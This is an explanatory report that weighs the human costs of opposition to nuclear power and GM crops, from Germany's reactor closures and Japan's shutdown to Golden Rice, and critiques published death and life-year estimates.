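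The working paper shows how much those choices affect the total. Valuing each life at $3 million, as the OECD has done for Germany, lowers it to $6.4 billion. A separate calculation using air monitors near the power plants roughly halves the cost of the deaths, to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. It counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, so it probably misses some deaths. Both changes together would bring the total to around $5 billion, or €4.5 billion, well inside the published range.

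Other estimates of the deaths differ widely. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, put the total since 2011 at 5,800. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) puts it at 24,000, but assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost electricity until 2023. In the model of Jarvis and colleagues, coal replaced only about two-thirds. Their estimate of 1,100 deaths a year would add up to roughly 13,000 by 2023.

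Jarvis and colleagues asked how likely a disaster would have to be to justify these costs. They assumed that the policy closed reactors ten years early and cost $250 billion over 21 years, and that an accident like Fukushima costs $750 billion, the top of the range they cite. The closures would then break even if Germany had a one in three chance of such an accident during those years. If the closures cost €3 billion a year, the chance would have to be nearly one in ten. One estimate they cite gives a 50 percent chance of an accident that bad somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years is 1 percent at most.

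The closures therefore seem to have done more harm than good, even at the low end of the estimates, but fear after Fukushima caused only part of the loss. An earlier government had already planned to close every reactor by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had only recently extended their lives. Some reactors would have closed in these years under the old plan anyway.

### Cold homes in Japan

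Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies imported more fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examined whether the higher prices killed people by making them heat their homes less.

Neidell and colleagues made use of the fact that electricity prices rose more in some regions than in others. The government approved household prices in each region based on the power companies' costs, so local demand did not drive the increases. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 percent of its electricity from reactors, and by 14 percent in Okinawa, which had none. Households used less electricity a month or two after a price rise, especially in winter, when most Japanese homes outside the north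 heat with electric air conditioners. The researchers then compared deaths at different temperatures and prices, and found that very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more.

Neidell and colleagues estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 largest cities, which hold 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country reacted the same way, the national total would be about 4,600. Poberejsky and Gex cite a figure of 4,500 from the later version, published in 2021.

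The shutdown may not have caused all of these deaths. Oil prices peaked in 2012, and the increase in Okinawa suggests that electricity would have become somewhat more expensive anyway. But the estimate leaves out pollution from the extra fossil fuel. Poberejsky and Gex cite research estimating that air pollution caused about 23,000 avoidable deaths between 2011 and 2017.

Japan's decision to stop reactors for inspection after an earthquake and tsunami had wrecked a plant was hardly panic. But the policy can be criticized for keeping them stopped for years, while the harm grew every winter.

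### The 318 million life-years

The largest estimate in this debate comes from Makarin and colleagues, who calculate that the slowdown in nuclear construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million life-years worldwide. They multiply 389 plants that were never built by 816,058 life-years for each, although the product is closer to 317 million. There are doubts about how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused, and therefore about the figure of 389. The estimate of life-years lost per plant has other problems.

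To get this estimate, Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements of particles in the air from 2001 to 2020 to compare the city nearest to each nuclear plant before and after the plant's first reactor started. Excluding China, where the effect was larger, particle levels fell by almost a fifth. The researchers converted this into a fall in fine particles, used a published index to convert that into a gain in life expectancy, and multiplied the gain by the area's population.

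The two figures seem to count different things under the same name. The 389 are reactors, but the 816,058 life-years are for a whole plant, which often has several reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants. At that ratio, there would be about 226 missing plants, and the total would fall to 184 million life-years.

Another difficulty is that the index measures what people gain from breathing cleaner air over a lifetime, while Makarin and colleagues present the result as life-years lost since 1986. They assume that the shortfall grew by about ten reactors a year, so many of the 389 would have opened too recently for their absence to have deprived anyone of a lifetime of clean air. The calculation also assumes that the missing plants would have stood in areas at least as crowded as those around existing ones, and that a plant displaced as much pollution in the 1980s as it does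 now.

The German figures allow a rough check of the published total of 318 million life-years. They imply about 21 deaths for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear electricity. A typical large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so over forty years it would prevent some 5,800 deaths. If each person who died lost ten years of life, that is 58,000 life-years per reactor and about 23 million for all 389, a fourteenth of the published total. Coal plants in many countries were dirtier than Germany's, so the true figure could be well above 23 million, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on the published total.

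Makarin and colleagues warn that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally", but journalists have been less careful. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* calls the finding preliminary but says the extra pollution killed more people than the meltdown "by several orders of magnitude". Scientific American reports that radiation from Chernobyl may cause tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years. Even if every case were fatal and shortened a life by fifteen years, the loss would be around a million life-years. By the German rate, the missing reactors would have prevented perhaps twenty times as much harm as Chernobyl's radiation caused, rather than hundreds or thousands of times as much.

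### The 2.3 million American deaths

Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the accident at Three Mile Island led to 2.3 million early deaths in the United States between 1979 and 2020, because the country burned fossil fuels that reactors could have replaced. They base this on the roughly 200 reactors they think the accident prevented, and they assume that engineers would have kept making reactors bigger. Under that assumption, a new reactor in 2020 would have had a capacity of about 4,000 megawatts, compared with about 1,250 for those now under construction.

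The 4,000-megawatt figure is an estimate based on patents. Reactors grew quickly in size in the years when inventors registered many patents on obtaining nuclear energy, and both trends stalled around 1980. Poberejsky and Gex estimate how many patents there would have been without the accident and convert them into capacity. They admit that the effect of patents on capacity is extremely hard to establish. Reactors may also have stopped growing for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of replacing so much power at once when a very large one shuts down.

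Next they assume the extra nuclear power replaces oil, then coal, then gas, while total electricity use stays the same. This avoids about 56 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Finally they multiply that by 40 deaths per million tonnes, a rate they derive from an official forecast about proposed rules for power plants. They use carbon dioxide as a stand-in for the soot and other pollutants that cause these deaths and come out of the same chimneys, but gas produces far less of those pollutants than coal does.

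The total changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Early deaths, 1979–2020 |
|---|---|
| 200 more reactors, growing to 4,000 megawatts, and 40 deaths per million tonnes | 2.26 million |
| The same, but reactors stay at about 1,000 megawatts | 1.23 million |
| Also 24.5 deaths per million tonnes, a European rate for coal | 0.75 million |
| Also only a quarter of the missing reactors due to the accident | 0.19 million |

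Poberejsky and Gex themselves give 1.23 million as an alternative, and they mention the European rate elsewhere in their paper. The quarter is an illustration, in line with the share of cancelled American reactors that fear can plausibly explain. The last figure could also be too low, because American coal plants in the 1980s had weaker pollution controls than today's. Still, nearly half of the headline number depends on giant reactors that nobody has built.

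### Accidents, waste, weapons and other fuels

Both large estimates count the pollution that more reactors would have prevented without subtracting the harm those reactors might have done. Makarin and colleagues say they can't measure the risk of meltdowns because there have been too few. The 389 additional reactors in their estimate would nearly double the world's 441, and if the new ones were as safe as the old, the chance of another Fukushima in any year would nearly double too. Such an accident costs $330 billion or more.

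But new reactors would probably have been safer than old ones. Makarin and colleagues found that reactors in democracies became older and riskier after Chernobyl relative to those elsewhere, because governments kept old ones running instead of replacing them. By their figures, engineers expect 3 to 60 damaged cores per 100 million years of operation in newer designs, compared with 1,000 in older ones. Fear of accidents may therefore have reduced the number of reactors and made the remaining ones more dangerous.

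Nuclear waste is a smaller cost. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates that waste storage and accident risk together cost €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. When they raised this to $30, about ten times the usual estimates, Germany's savings from the closures rose to only $2 billion a year.

Nobody in this literature has estimated the harm from the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that enriches uranium for reactors has much of the equipment it needs to make a bomb, so a world with hundreds more reactors might have had more nuclear-armed states. Reactors can also become targets. *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (Hinderstein, 2026) recounts how Russian troops seized Europe's largest nuclear plant, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, in 2022. In February 2025 a Russian drone damaged the $2.6 billion shelter over the ruined reactor at Chernobyl. A single nuclear war could outweigh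 all the deaths from coal, but nobody knows how much more likely the extra reactors would have made one.

The harm from giving up nuclear power also depends on what replaces it. Coal was the main alternative to reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and it is by far the deadliest. When a large American nuclear plant closed in 2012, gas replaced it, and gas emits less than half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same electricity. Renewable energy could reduce the harm further. Jarvis and colleagues tested a case in which the closures led Germany to build extra wind and solar power, rising steadily towards 30 terawatt-hours a year. The yearly cost of the closures fell by only $1.8 billion, to $10.4 billion, because the extra capacity opened gradually and replaced only part of the lost nuclear electricity.

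### Deaths from the response to an accident

Fear of radiation can also do harm even if a country doesn't change how it makes electricity. After the Fukushima accident, about 170,000 people left their homes. Neidell and colleagues cite a newspaper's 2015 count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. By 2020 the Japanese government had counted 2,313 disaster-related deaths among the evacuees, none of them linked to radiation. About 90 percent of the dead were over 66.

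| Cause of death in Japan | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Radiation | None directly attributed by 2019; one projection of 130 eventually |
| Evacuation and its aftermath | 1,232 by 2015; 2,313 by 2020 |
| Cold, after electricity prices rose | At least 1,280 in 21 cities; perhaps 4,500 nationally |
| Pollution from replacement fuels | About 23,000 from 2011 to 2017 |

Neidell and colleagues conclude that stopping the reactors killed more people than the accident did. With the government's later count of deaths from the accident, this is true only if one extends their estimate beyond the 21 cities they studied or adds deaths from pollution.

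Not every evacuation death should be blamed on panic. Officials first cleared the area within 2 kilometres of the plant and later extended this to 20 kilometres, while three cores were melting and nobody knew how much radioactivity would escape. Poberejsky and Gex report that residents of the two worst-affected towns avoided an average dose of about 40 millisieverts by leaving. Researchers have detected a rise in cancer only at doses of about 100 millisieverts and above. These figures are a good argument for letting people home sooner and taking more care over moving the old and frail, but they do not show that the first evacuation orders were unreasonable.

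The extra radiation that reached Greece from Chernobyl was far too weak to harm a pregnancy, but births there fell by almost a quarter in January 1987, about nine months after the accident. Trichopoulos and colleagues (1987), in *The victims of Chernobyl in Greece*, inferred that women had ended about 2,500 otherwise wanted pregnancies out of fear. They based this figure on the drop in births, not on a count of abortions, so couples who put off having children could account for part of the fall.

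In Ukraine, worry about the Chernobyl accident lasted for decades. Scientific American describes a survey taken twenty years later, in which people who had received an extra dose equal to one year of natural background radiation were less satisfied with their lives, had more diagnosed mental disorders and expected to die younger. A dose that small would hardly have affected their physical health. But the accident did cause epidemics of thyroid cancer in the worst-hit parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, though only 1 to 2 percent of cases were fatal. People there also had good reason to distrust a government that had waited 36 hours before telling residents about it.

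### The return of support

Public support for nuclear power has recovered in several countries, but slowly. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59 percent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 43 percent in 2020. That is below the 69 percent who approved in 1977, although the questions differed. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the law requiring the country to give up nuclear power. In Japan, power companies had by February 2024 restarted 12 of the 54 reactors the country had before the Fukushima accident. In January 2026 the owner of Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

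Opposition to nuclear power faded much faster in Ukraine. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes how huge protests against nuclear power in 1989 drew on anger at Soviet rule. After independence, the country was poor and desperately short of energy. Even people living with the consequences of the worst nuclear accident in history accepted reactors again within a few years, because they needed the power. By the thirtieth anniversary of the accident, reactors supplied more than half of Ukraine's electricity.

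Italy, which had much less fallout from Chernobyl, voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its plants. Hinderstein thinks public approval of nuclear power has never recovered in many places. German opinion was also slow to change. In 2015, four years into the closures, 81 percent of Germans still supported them. Few would have noticed the deaths from coal pollution, since nobody can trace a particular death to a particular plant.

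The nuclear industry may not recover even where public opinion does. A company can restart a reactor it has maintained, but Germany had shut all its reactors by 2023, and replacing them would mean building new ones with few experienced workers. Hinderstein worries that the present enthusiasm could itself lead opinion to turn against nuclear power again. The Trump administration has tried to loosen American safety regulation to speed up construction, and an accident in one of the new designs would probably set the industry back again.

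## How opposition to GM crops changed the law and what farmers grew

Opposition to GM crops grew out of laboratory studies, distrust of governments and dislike of the companies that sold the seed. No GM crop has caused a disaster comparable to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Farmers began planting the crops widely in 1996, and by 2019 they were growing them on about 190 million hectares, nearly eight times the area of the United Kingdom, with hardly any of that land in Europe.

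### Potatoes, a prince and the British supermarkets

British shoppers willingly bought GM food at first. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled as GM, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. In March that year the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that British beef was safe. That gave people good reason to doubt what officials told them about food.

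In June 1998 Prince Charles wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that genetic modification took mankind into "realms that belong to God". In August the biochemist Arpad Pusztai, of the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that deters insects. The institute suspended him within days. In February 1999 about twenty scientists publicly defended him, and the newspapers took up the cause. When Tony Blair said he was happy to eat GM food, the *Daily Mirror* pictured him as Frankenstein's monster under the headline "The Prime Monster".

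Pusztai had published nothing on the potatoes when he went on television, and no company was selling them. The Royal Society reviewed the data it could get and judged in June 1999 that the experiments were too flawed to support any conclusion. In October, Pusztai and a colleague, Stanley Ewen, published part of the work in *The Lancet*. They had fed rats for ten days on GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin added. A difference between the GM diet and the lectin diet would point to the modification itself as the cause, and they reported such differences in the gut lining. But each group had only six rats, and critics in the same issue pointed out that the potatoes also differed in their nutrients.

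The alarm went well beyond what this evidence supported, and it changed what shops sold. By the end of 1999, the big supermarkets were taking GM ingredients out of their own-brand foods, the tomato purée was off the shelves, and seed companies had agreed to delay commercial planting until the government finished a set of field trials.

Those trials examined a more reasonable worry, about wildlife. On roughly 60 fields or more per crop, researchers sowed half of each field with a GM variety that tolerates a particular weedkiller and half with a conventional variety. In 2003 they reported that GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds, which farmland birds eat, than the conventional crops, while GM maize had more. The differences came from the weedkiller and when farmers sprayed it, not from the crops' genes.

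### Caterpillars and milkweed

The best-known scare in America concerned the monarch butterfly. For *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae*, Losey, Rayor and Carter (1999) dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from insect-resistant maize and fed them to caterpillars in a laboratory. After four days, 44 percent of the caterpillars had died, while all those fed leaves with ordinary pollen had survived. The researchers had judged the amount of pollen by eye, and nobody yet knew how much of it caterpillars encountered in the wild.

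Other scientists measured the risk to monarch caterpillars and reported in 2001 that pollen from most GM maize was harmless at the densities found on milkweed near fields. Pollen from one type was toxic enough to matter, but that type made up less than 2 percent of American maize and was being phased out. The fear about pollen was largely a false alarm, though people needed these measurements to know that.

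GM crops may have hurt the monarch in another way. Farmers who grow crops that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate can spray whole fields with it, which kills the milkweed that monarch caterpillars eat. Pleasants and Oberhauser (2013) estimated that milkweed declined by 58 percent in the American Midwest between 1999 and 2010. Researchers still disagree about how much of the butterfly's decline the loss of milkweed caused.

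### The European halt

The EU stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998, although it never passed a law against them. Under the rules at the time, approval needed the support of member governments, and they stopped giving it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for sale as food.

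The EU's own scientific committees had given favourable opinions on many of the crops awaiting approval. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays were unjustified but did not rule on whether GM food was safe. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The demand for labelling in 1999 was fair, but the five-year halt in approvals was hard to defend on safety grounds.

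Ending the halt made little difference to what farmers grew. One insect-resistant maize, approved in 1998, remained almost the only GM crop that Europeans could plant, and Spain grew most of it. A 2015 law let countries ban cultivation without showing that a crop was dangerous, and 17 of them used it. European farmers kept feeding their animals imported soya, most of it GM.

Romanian farmers were growing GM soya on more than 100,000 hectares when the country joined the EU in 2007. The law alone made them stop, because the EU had not approved the crop for planting. The total area of soya fell by more than half within two years, though changes in farm subsidies may also have contributed.

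Elsewhere, the effects of the law are harder to separate from those of the market. Rothamsted Research, a British agricultural institute, says the EU's rules have strongly impeded plant biotechnology for twenty years. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, published by the campaign group GMWatch, says instead that consumers and the market kept GM crops out. Two American cases support the market explanation. Monsanto, then the largest seller of GM seed, gave up its insect-resistant potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other buyers refused it, and shelved a GM wheat in 2004 because farmers feared losing customers abroad. Neither crop was banned in the United States. But the buyers were also responding to alarm about GM crops, so alarm played a part even where the market kept them out.

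### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 drought left about 13 million people in southern Africa short of food, including more than 2 million in Zambia. The United States offered maize, some of it GM. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, saying that hunger was no reason to give his people poison. He sent scientists abroad to investigate, and in October his government took their advice and made the refusal final.

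Americans had by then eaten GM maize for six years without any known harm, and the World Health Organization considered it safe. The Zambian scientists replied that their people ate far more maize than Americans. They also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain and that it would cross with local varieties. Zimbabwe and Malawi addressed that risk by accepting the aid only if it was milled first. Zambia refused even milled maize, which makes sense only if its leaders thought the food itself was dangerous.

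In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg blames European influence for much of Africa's resistance to GM crops. Some of that influence was commercial. African exporters worried that European buyers would turn them away, and some buyers probably would have.

Zambia's refusal of GM maize probably left some people hungrier, since villagers broke into stores to take it. But aid agencies brought in other food, and the mass famine that many had predicted did not happen. The refusal is often given as an example of alarm that killed people, but no reliable count of deaths exists.

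### Aubergines in India and Bangladesh

Caterpillars of the fruit and shoot borer ruin much of South Asia's aubergine crop, and farmers spray heavily against them. Mahyco, an Indian company part-owned by Monsanto, used a bacterial gene much like the one in GM maize to develop an aubergine that makes its own insecticide. India's regulatory committee approved it in October 2009. After heated public meetings, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, halted its release indefinitely in February 2010.

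Ramesh pointed out that scientists disagreed, that several state governments objected and that the company had run many of the safety tests itself. He also saw no urgent need for the crop. These were decent reasons for a short delay to commission independent tests, but poor reasons for a halt of many years, particularly once people in a neighboring country were eating the same vegetable.

Bangladesh approved insect-resistant GM eggplant in October 2013. A public research institute bred the gene into local varieties, and farmers may save the seed. Twenty farmers planted it in 2014 and about 27,000 in 2018. Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Farmers in half the villages received the GM seed, and the rest received the same variety without the added gene. The GM growers harvested about 40 percent more than the others, spent about half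 as much on pesticides, and reported fewer symptoms of pesticide poisoning.

Researchers assigned villages at random in the Bangladeshi trial, so it provides much better evidence than most studies of GM crops, in which the more skilful farmers may have been the first to buy the new seed. But the trial covered a single season in four districts, so it cannot show whether the gains will last if the borer becomes resistant. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that insect-resistant maize raised productivity by 30 percent on Philippine farms, but ISAAA promotes biotechnology and the figure comes from surveys.

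### A rat study and its retraction

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues reported that rats fed GM maize, the weedkiller Roundup, or both for two years developed more tumours and died sooner than rats in a control group. The study compared 180 treated rats with 20 controls and included photographs of rats with large tumours. Two months later Kenya cited the study when it banned imports of GM food, and the ban lasted ten years.

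The rats were in groups of ten, with nine treated groups and one control group of each sex. Rats of this strain often develop tumours as they age. If seven in ten would do so on any diet, then by chance about one group in seven would have five or fewer rats with tumours, and another one in seven would have nine or ten. With so many groups and so few controls, some alarming comparisons were almost certain. Larger doses also did not consistently do more harm.

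The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study within weeks. The journal retracted it in November 2013, saying it had found no fraud but the results were inconclusive. Séralini objected and republished the paper elsewhere. An EU-funded project later fed the same type of maize to rats for two years, with 50 of each sex in a group, and found no harm. Other scientists had pointed out the study's main faults in the first few days, so Kenya's government could have learned of them before it acted.

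### What the National Academies found in 2016

A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reviewed some 900 studies for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared trends in cancer, obesity, coeliac disease and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. The comparison showed no sign of harm from GM food.

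That comparison could miss a small effect, or one that something else cancelled out. No study had followed individuals for years and recorded how much GM food they ate. The finding also covers only crops then on sale, and the committee thought regulators should judge new ones by their traits rather than by the method used to make them. Insect-resistant crops had reduced losses and insecticide use, but the committee saw no sign that GM technology had made national yields of American maize, soya or cotton rise faster than before.

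### Estimates of what delay cost

Golden Rice is the best-known delayed GM crop, but economists have also studied others. In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), Wesseler, Smart and colleagues looked at a disease-resistant banana in Uganda, insect-resistant maize in Kenya and an insect-resistant cowpea in west Africa. They estimated how fast farmers would adopt each crop, how much extra food it would provide, and how many deaths from malnutrition that food would prevent. For Nigeria, they estimated that delaying the cowpea by one year would cost $33 million to $46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 additional deaths.

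Their model also includes the value of waiting, because regulators may learn more about a crop's safety in the meantime. It calculates how large the feared harm would have to be to make a delay worthwhile. The faster new information arrives, the easier a delay is to justify, which favors a short halt for tests over one with no end date.

The estimate of lives lost to the delay spans a thirtyfold range, so it shows little more than that the delay probably caused some deaths. It also depends on the assumptions that the crops would perform in farmers' fields as they had in trials, and that regulators caused the delay. Nigeria approved the GM cowpea in 2019.

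Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022), in *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation*, asked what would happen if Europeans grew GM maize, soya, cotton, rapeseed and sugar beet as widely as Americans do. They took average yield gains from earlier field studies and assumed that higher European harvests would mean less land cleared for farming elsewhere. They estimated that emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equivalent to 7.5 percent of Europe's agricultural emissions. At $50 a tonne, this reduction would be worth about $1.7 billion a year, close to the climate damage that Jarvis and colleagues attributed to Germany's nuclear closures.

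Most of this saving would come from farmers abroad not clearing forests and grassland, which nobody can observe directly. The saving also depends on the yield gains, so it could be a good deal smaller if the National Academies were right that GM seed had not visibly sped up the growth of national yields. Two of the three researchers worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours technological answers to environmental problems.

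The Bangladeshi trial produced the most reliable of these results, but also the narrowest. It shows that Indian aubergine growers have probably lost income and breathed in more insecticide than they needed to, but it does not support claims that opposition to GM crops has killed millions.

### Weeds, seed companies and the right to choose

Many opponents of GM crops would say this misses their point, because they object to the companies that control the seed, the weedkillers used with it and eating something they did not choose. Feeding studies cannot answer these objections, which do not depend on mistaken beliefs about food safety.

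The evidence supports the complaint about weedkillers. Benbrook (2012) estimated that between 1996 and 2011, herbicide-tolerant crops increased American herbicide use by 239 million kilograms, while insect-resistant ones reduced insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Weight is a crude measure, since some of the herbicides that glyphosate replaced were more toxic. But farmers relied on glyphosate so heavily that dozens of weed species evolved resistance to it, and many farmers went back to older chemicals. The National Academies called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. The European Parliament and Council also acknowledge the problem in the preamble to their *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), but add that it can arise with herbicide-tolerant plants however they were bred.

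The complaint about corporate control is partly right. MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie (2023), writing for the US Department of Agriculture, found that two companies sold about 72 percent of American maize seed and 66 percent of soya seed. Between 1990 and 2020, seed prices for the mainly GM crops rose by 463 percent, while the prices farmers got for their crops rose by 56 percent. In 2013 the US Supreme Court confirmed that a farmer could not grow new seed from patented soya without permission. But farmers were buying new hybrid maize seed every year long before GM seed existed, and mergers would have concentrated the industry to some extent anyway. Bangladesh's GM aubergine shows that a GM crop can be grown without this kind of corporate control. Costly regulation may even strengthen the large companies, because small breeders cannot afford it.

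Whether people should have a right to choose if they eat GM food is a question of values, and evidence can only show whether they are able to exercise that right. Someone may avoid GM food without believing it is poisonous, just as others avoid eggs from caged hens. Labels let people in Europe do this. Gene editing has reopened the dispute because the EU and England have decided that some edited food needs no label.

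### Gene editing and the law in 2026

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, without adding genes from a species it could not cross with. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM laws also covered plants edited this way. According to the European Commission, the EU adopted new rules for these plants on 17 June 2026, but the old ones apply until the new ones take effect on 17 July 2028.

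The new law puts edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants, which could have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, are exempt from the GM rules, but the law caps the number and size of the changes they may contain. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need authorisation. These include any plant edited to make a known insecticide or tolerate a herbicide, and critics' worry about weeds directly shaped the herbicide rule.

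Europe has relaxed its rules for a newer technology but kept them for the crops that alarmed people in 1999, which contain genes from species they could not cross with. The European Parliament and Council say that such plants might carry specific risks and that there is no sign the existing rules need changing. A European farmer who wanted to grow the Bangladeshi aubergine would therefore face the same procedure as before.

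England moved earlier, with Precision Breeding Regulations that came into force in November 2025. In *Meet your new gene edited food*, Portas (2026) suggests that they may revive memories of the "frankenfoods" row. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British food and environment ministry, describes the English and EU rules as similar, but they differ in some ways that matter to the critics. CITP (2026), a British trade policy research centre, compares their labelling rules.

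| | England, since November 2025 | EU, from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under lighter rules | Those that traditional breeding could have produced | The same, with limits on the number and size of changes |
| Herbicide-tolerant plants | Can qualify | Excluded |
| Label on seed | Not yet required | Required |
| Label on food | Not required | Not required |
| Organic farming | Certifiers exclude them | The law excludes them |

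The campaign group Beyond GM, two organic farmers and a food writer challenged the English regulations in court. In *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State*, Johnson (2026) ruled on 4 June 2026 that the decision to make the regulations was irrational in law. Officials had wrongly told the farming minister that the 2023 Act gave him no power to require labels on edited food. The minister knew that organic farmers and many consumers wanted labels, but he went ahead so that England could attract investment ahead of the EU. The judge thought this choice might have been lawful if the minister had understood his powers.

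Johnson did not rule that the food was unsafe. He rejected the claimants' other arguments, which concerned human rights, protected habitats and the limits of the Act. He found that organic businesses could still avoid edited crops, but that doing so would be "significantly more difficult". To avoid them, shoppers would have to buy organic food or rely on voluntary labels. Laboratory tests cannot always identify edited plants, because some have exactly the same DNA as conventional ones, so a compulsory label would depend on honest paperwork all along the supply chain.

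The judge left open what should happen to the regulations. GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid* reports that a minister eleven days into the job decided on 23 June to keep the policy of not requiring labels. It also reports that the claimants have brought a second case. Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, reported that the court would return to the first case in November.

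The EU's law also faces a challenge from farmers, breeders and food companies, who have asked the European Court of Justice to strike it down. Their lawyer told GMWatch that getting the case admitted would be difficult. They object to the missing labels, the risk of contamination and the patents. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that the law bars patents on traits that occur in nature and preserves farmers' right to save seed.

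A trade deal may settle the English dispute before the courts do. On 20 November 2026 Britain and the EU agreed to share most of their food rules. The British Agriculture Bureau's *EU-UK SPS Deal* (2026) says England's regulations will stay until July 2028, when EU law will replace them and apply across the United Kingdom. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, reports fears that Britain will lose its faster approvals. The change would at least give organic growers labels on seed, but food in shops would still be unlabelled.

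## Golden Rice: what delayed it and what the delay cost

Golden Rice is a GM rice whose yellow grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice makes beta-carotene in its leaves but not in the part people eat. In 1999 a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer added genes from a daffodil and a bacterium so that the grain would make it too. They intended it for poor children who eat little besides rice. Severe vitamin A deficiency can blind a child, and a milder deficiency makes measles and diarrhoea more dangerous.

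In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed an open letter urging Greenpeace to stop opposing GM crops, and Golden Rice in particular. They asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking the rice and that it was still not ready after more than twenty years of research. It matters which side was right because people who say that fear of technology kills cite Golden Rice more than any other crop.

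### What India would have had to fear

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. Earlier research on India had estimated that Golden Rice could save a year of healthy life for $3 to $19, much less than other remedies cost, yet no government had approved it. Wesseler and Zilberman inferred that governments saw some additional cost, and calculated how large it would have to be to explain India's delay.

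They used a real-options model, which, like the one in Wesseler's later study of African crops, puts a value on waiting for information before a decision that can't be undone. The government in the model can introduce the rice immediately, collecting the benefits but risking whatever harm it fears. Or it can wait until it learns whether the harm is real, and lose the benefits in the meantime. The value of waiting is

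*q* × *B* × *h* / (*d* + *h*)

Here *B* is the net benefit of the rice, $2.76 billion, and *q* is the chance that the fear proves groundless, which they set at one half. The answer arrives at a rate *h* of 0.1 a year, so the average wait is ten years, and the discount rate *d* is about 3 percent. Waiting is then worth $1.07 billion. Introducing the rice at once is worth $2.76 billion minus the feared cost, so a government would wait only if it feared a cost of at least $1.7 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $199 million a year.

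As in the African study, a delay is easier to justify when an answer is near. A dollar of feared harm counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost when the average wait is ten years, and $1.89 when it is two. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents do best to raise new objections shortly before a decision.

The $199 million is inferred: it is the amount the Indian government would have had to fear if it was deliberately holding back a finished crop. Wesseler and Zilberman treat it as a measure of the opponents' power, which also assumes that opponents caused the fear. If there was no finished crop to approve, the figure measures neither the government's fear nor the opponents' power. GMWatch's *Bringing GM Golden Rice down to earth* makes a version of this objection, complaining that such estimates leave out the Philippines, the only country where release was in sight.

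### Where the 1.4 million life-years come from

Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated that India lost about 1.4 million disability-adjusted life-years over a decade because of the delay. This measure combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health, weighted by how bad the illness is, so the total includes harm to children who go blind but survive.

By their figures, India lost about 2.3 million of these life-years annually to vitamin A deficiency, which killed about 71,600 young children. They used a pessimistic scenario in which Golden Rice saves about 204,000 life-years a year, or 9 percent of the burden. Farmers adopt it slowly at first, then faster, until adoption levels off. Wesseler and Zilberman added up all the future savings, giving later years less weight. Starting in 2002 would save 5,567,000 life-years, which is 1,425,000 more than the 4,142,000 saved by starting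 in 2012.

This figure includes losses after 2012. Few farmers would have grown the rice in its first years, so uptake after a 2012 start would have taken time to catch up with the level an earlier start would have reached.

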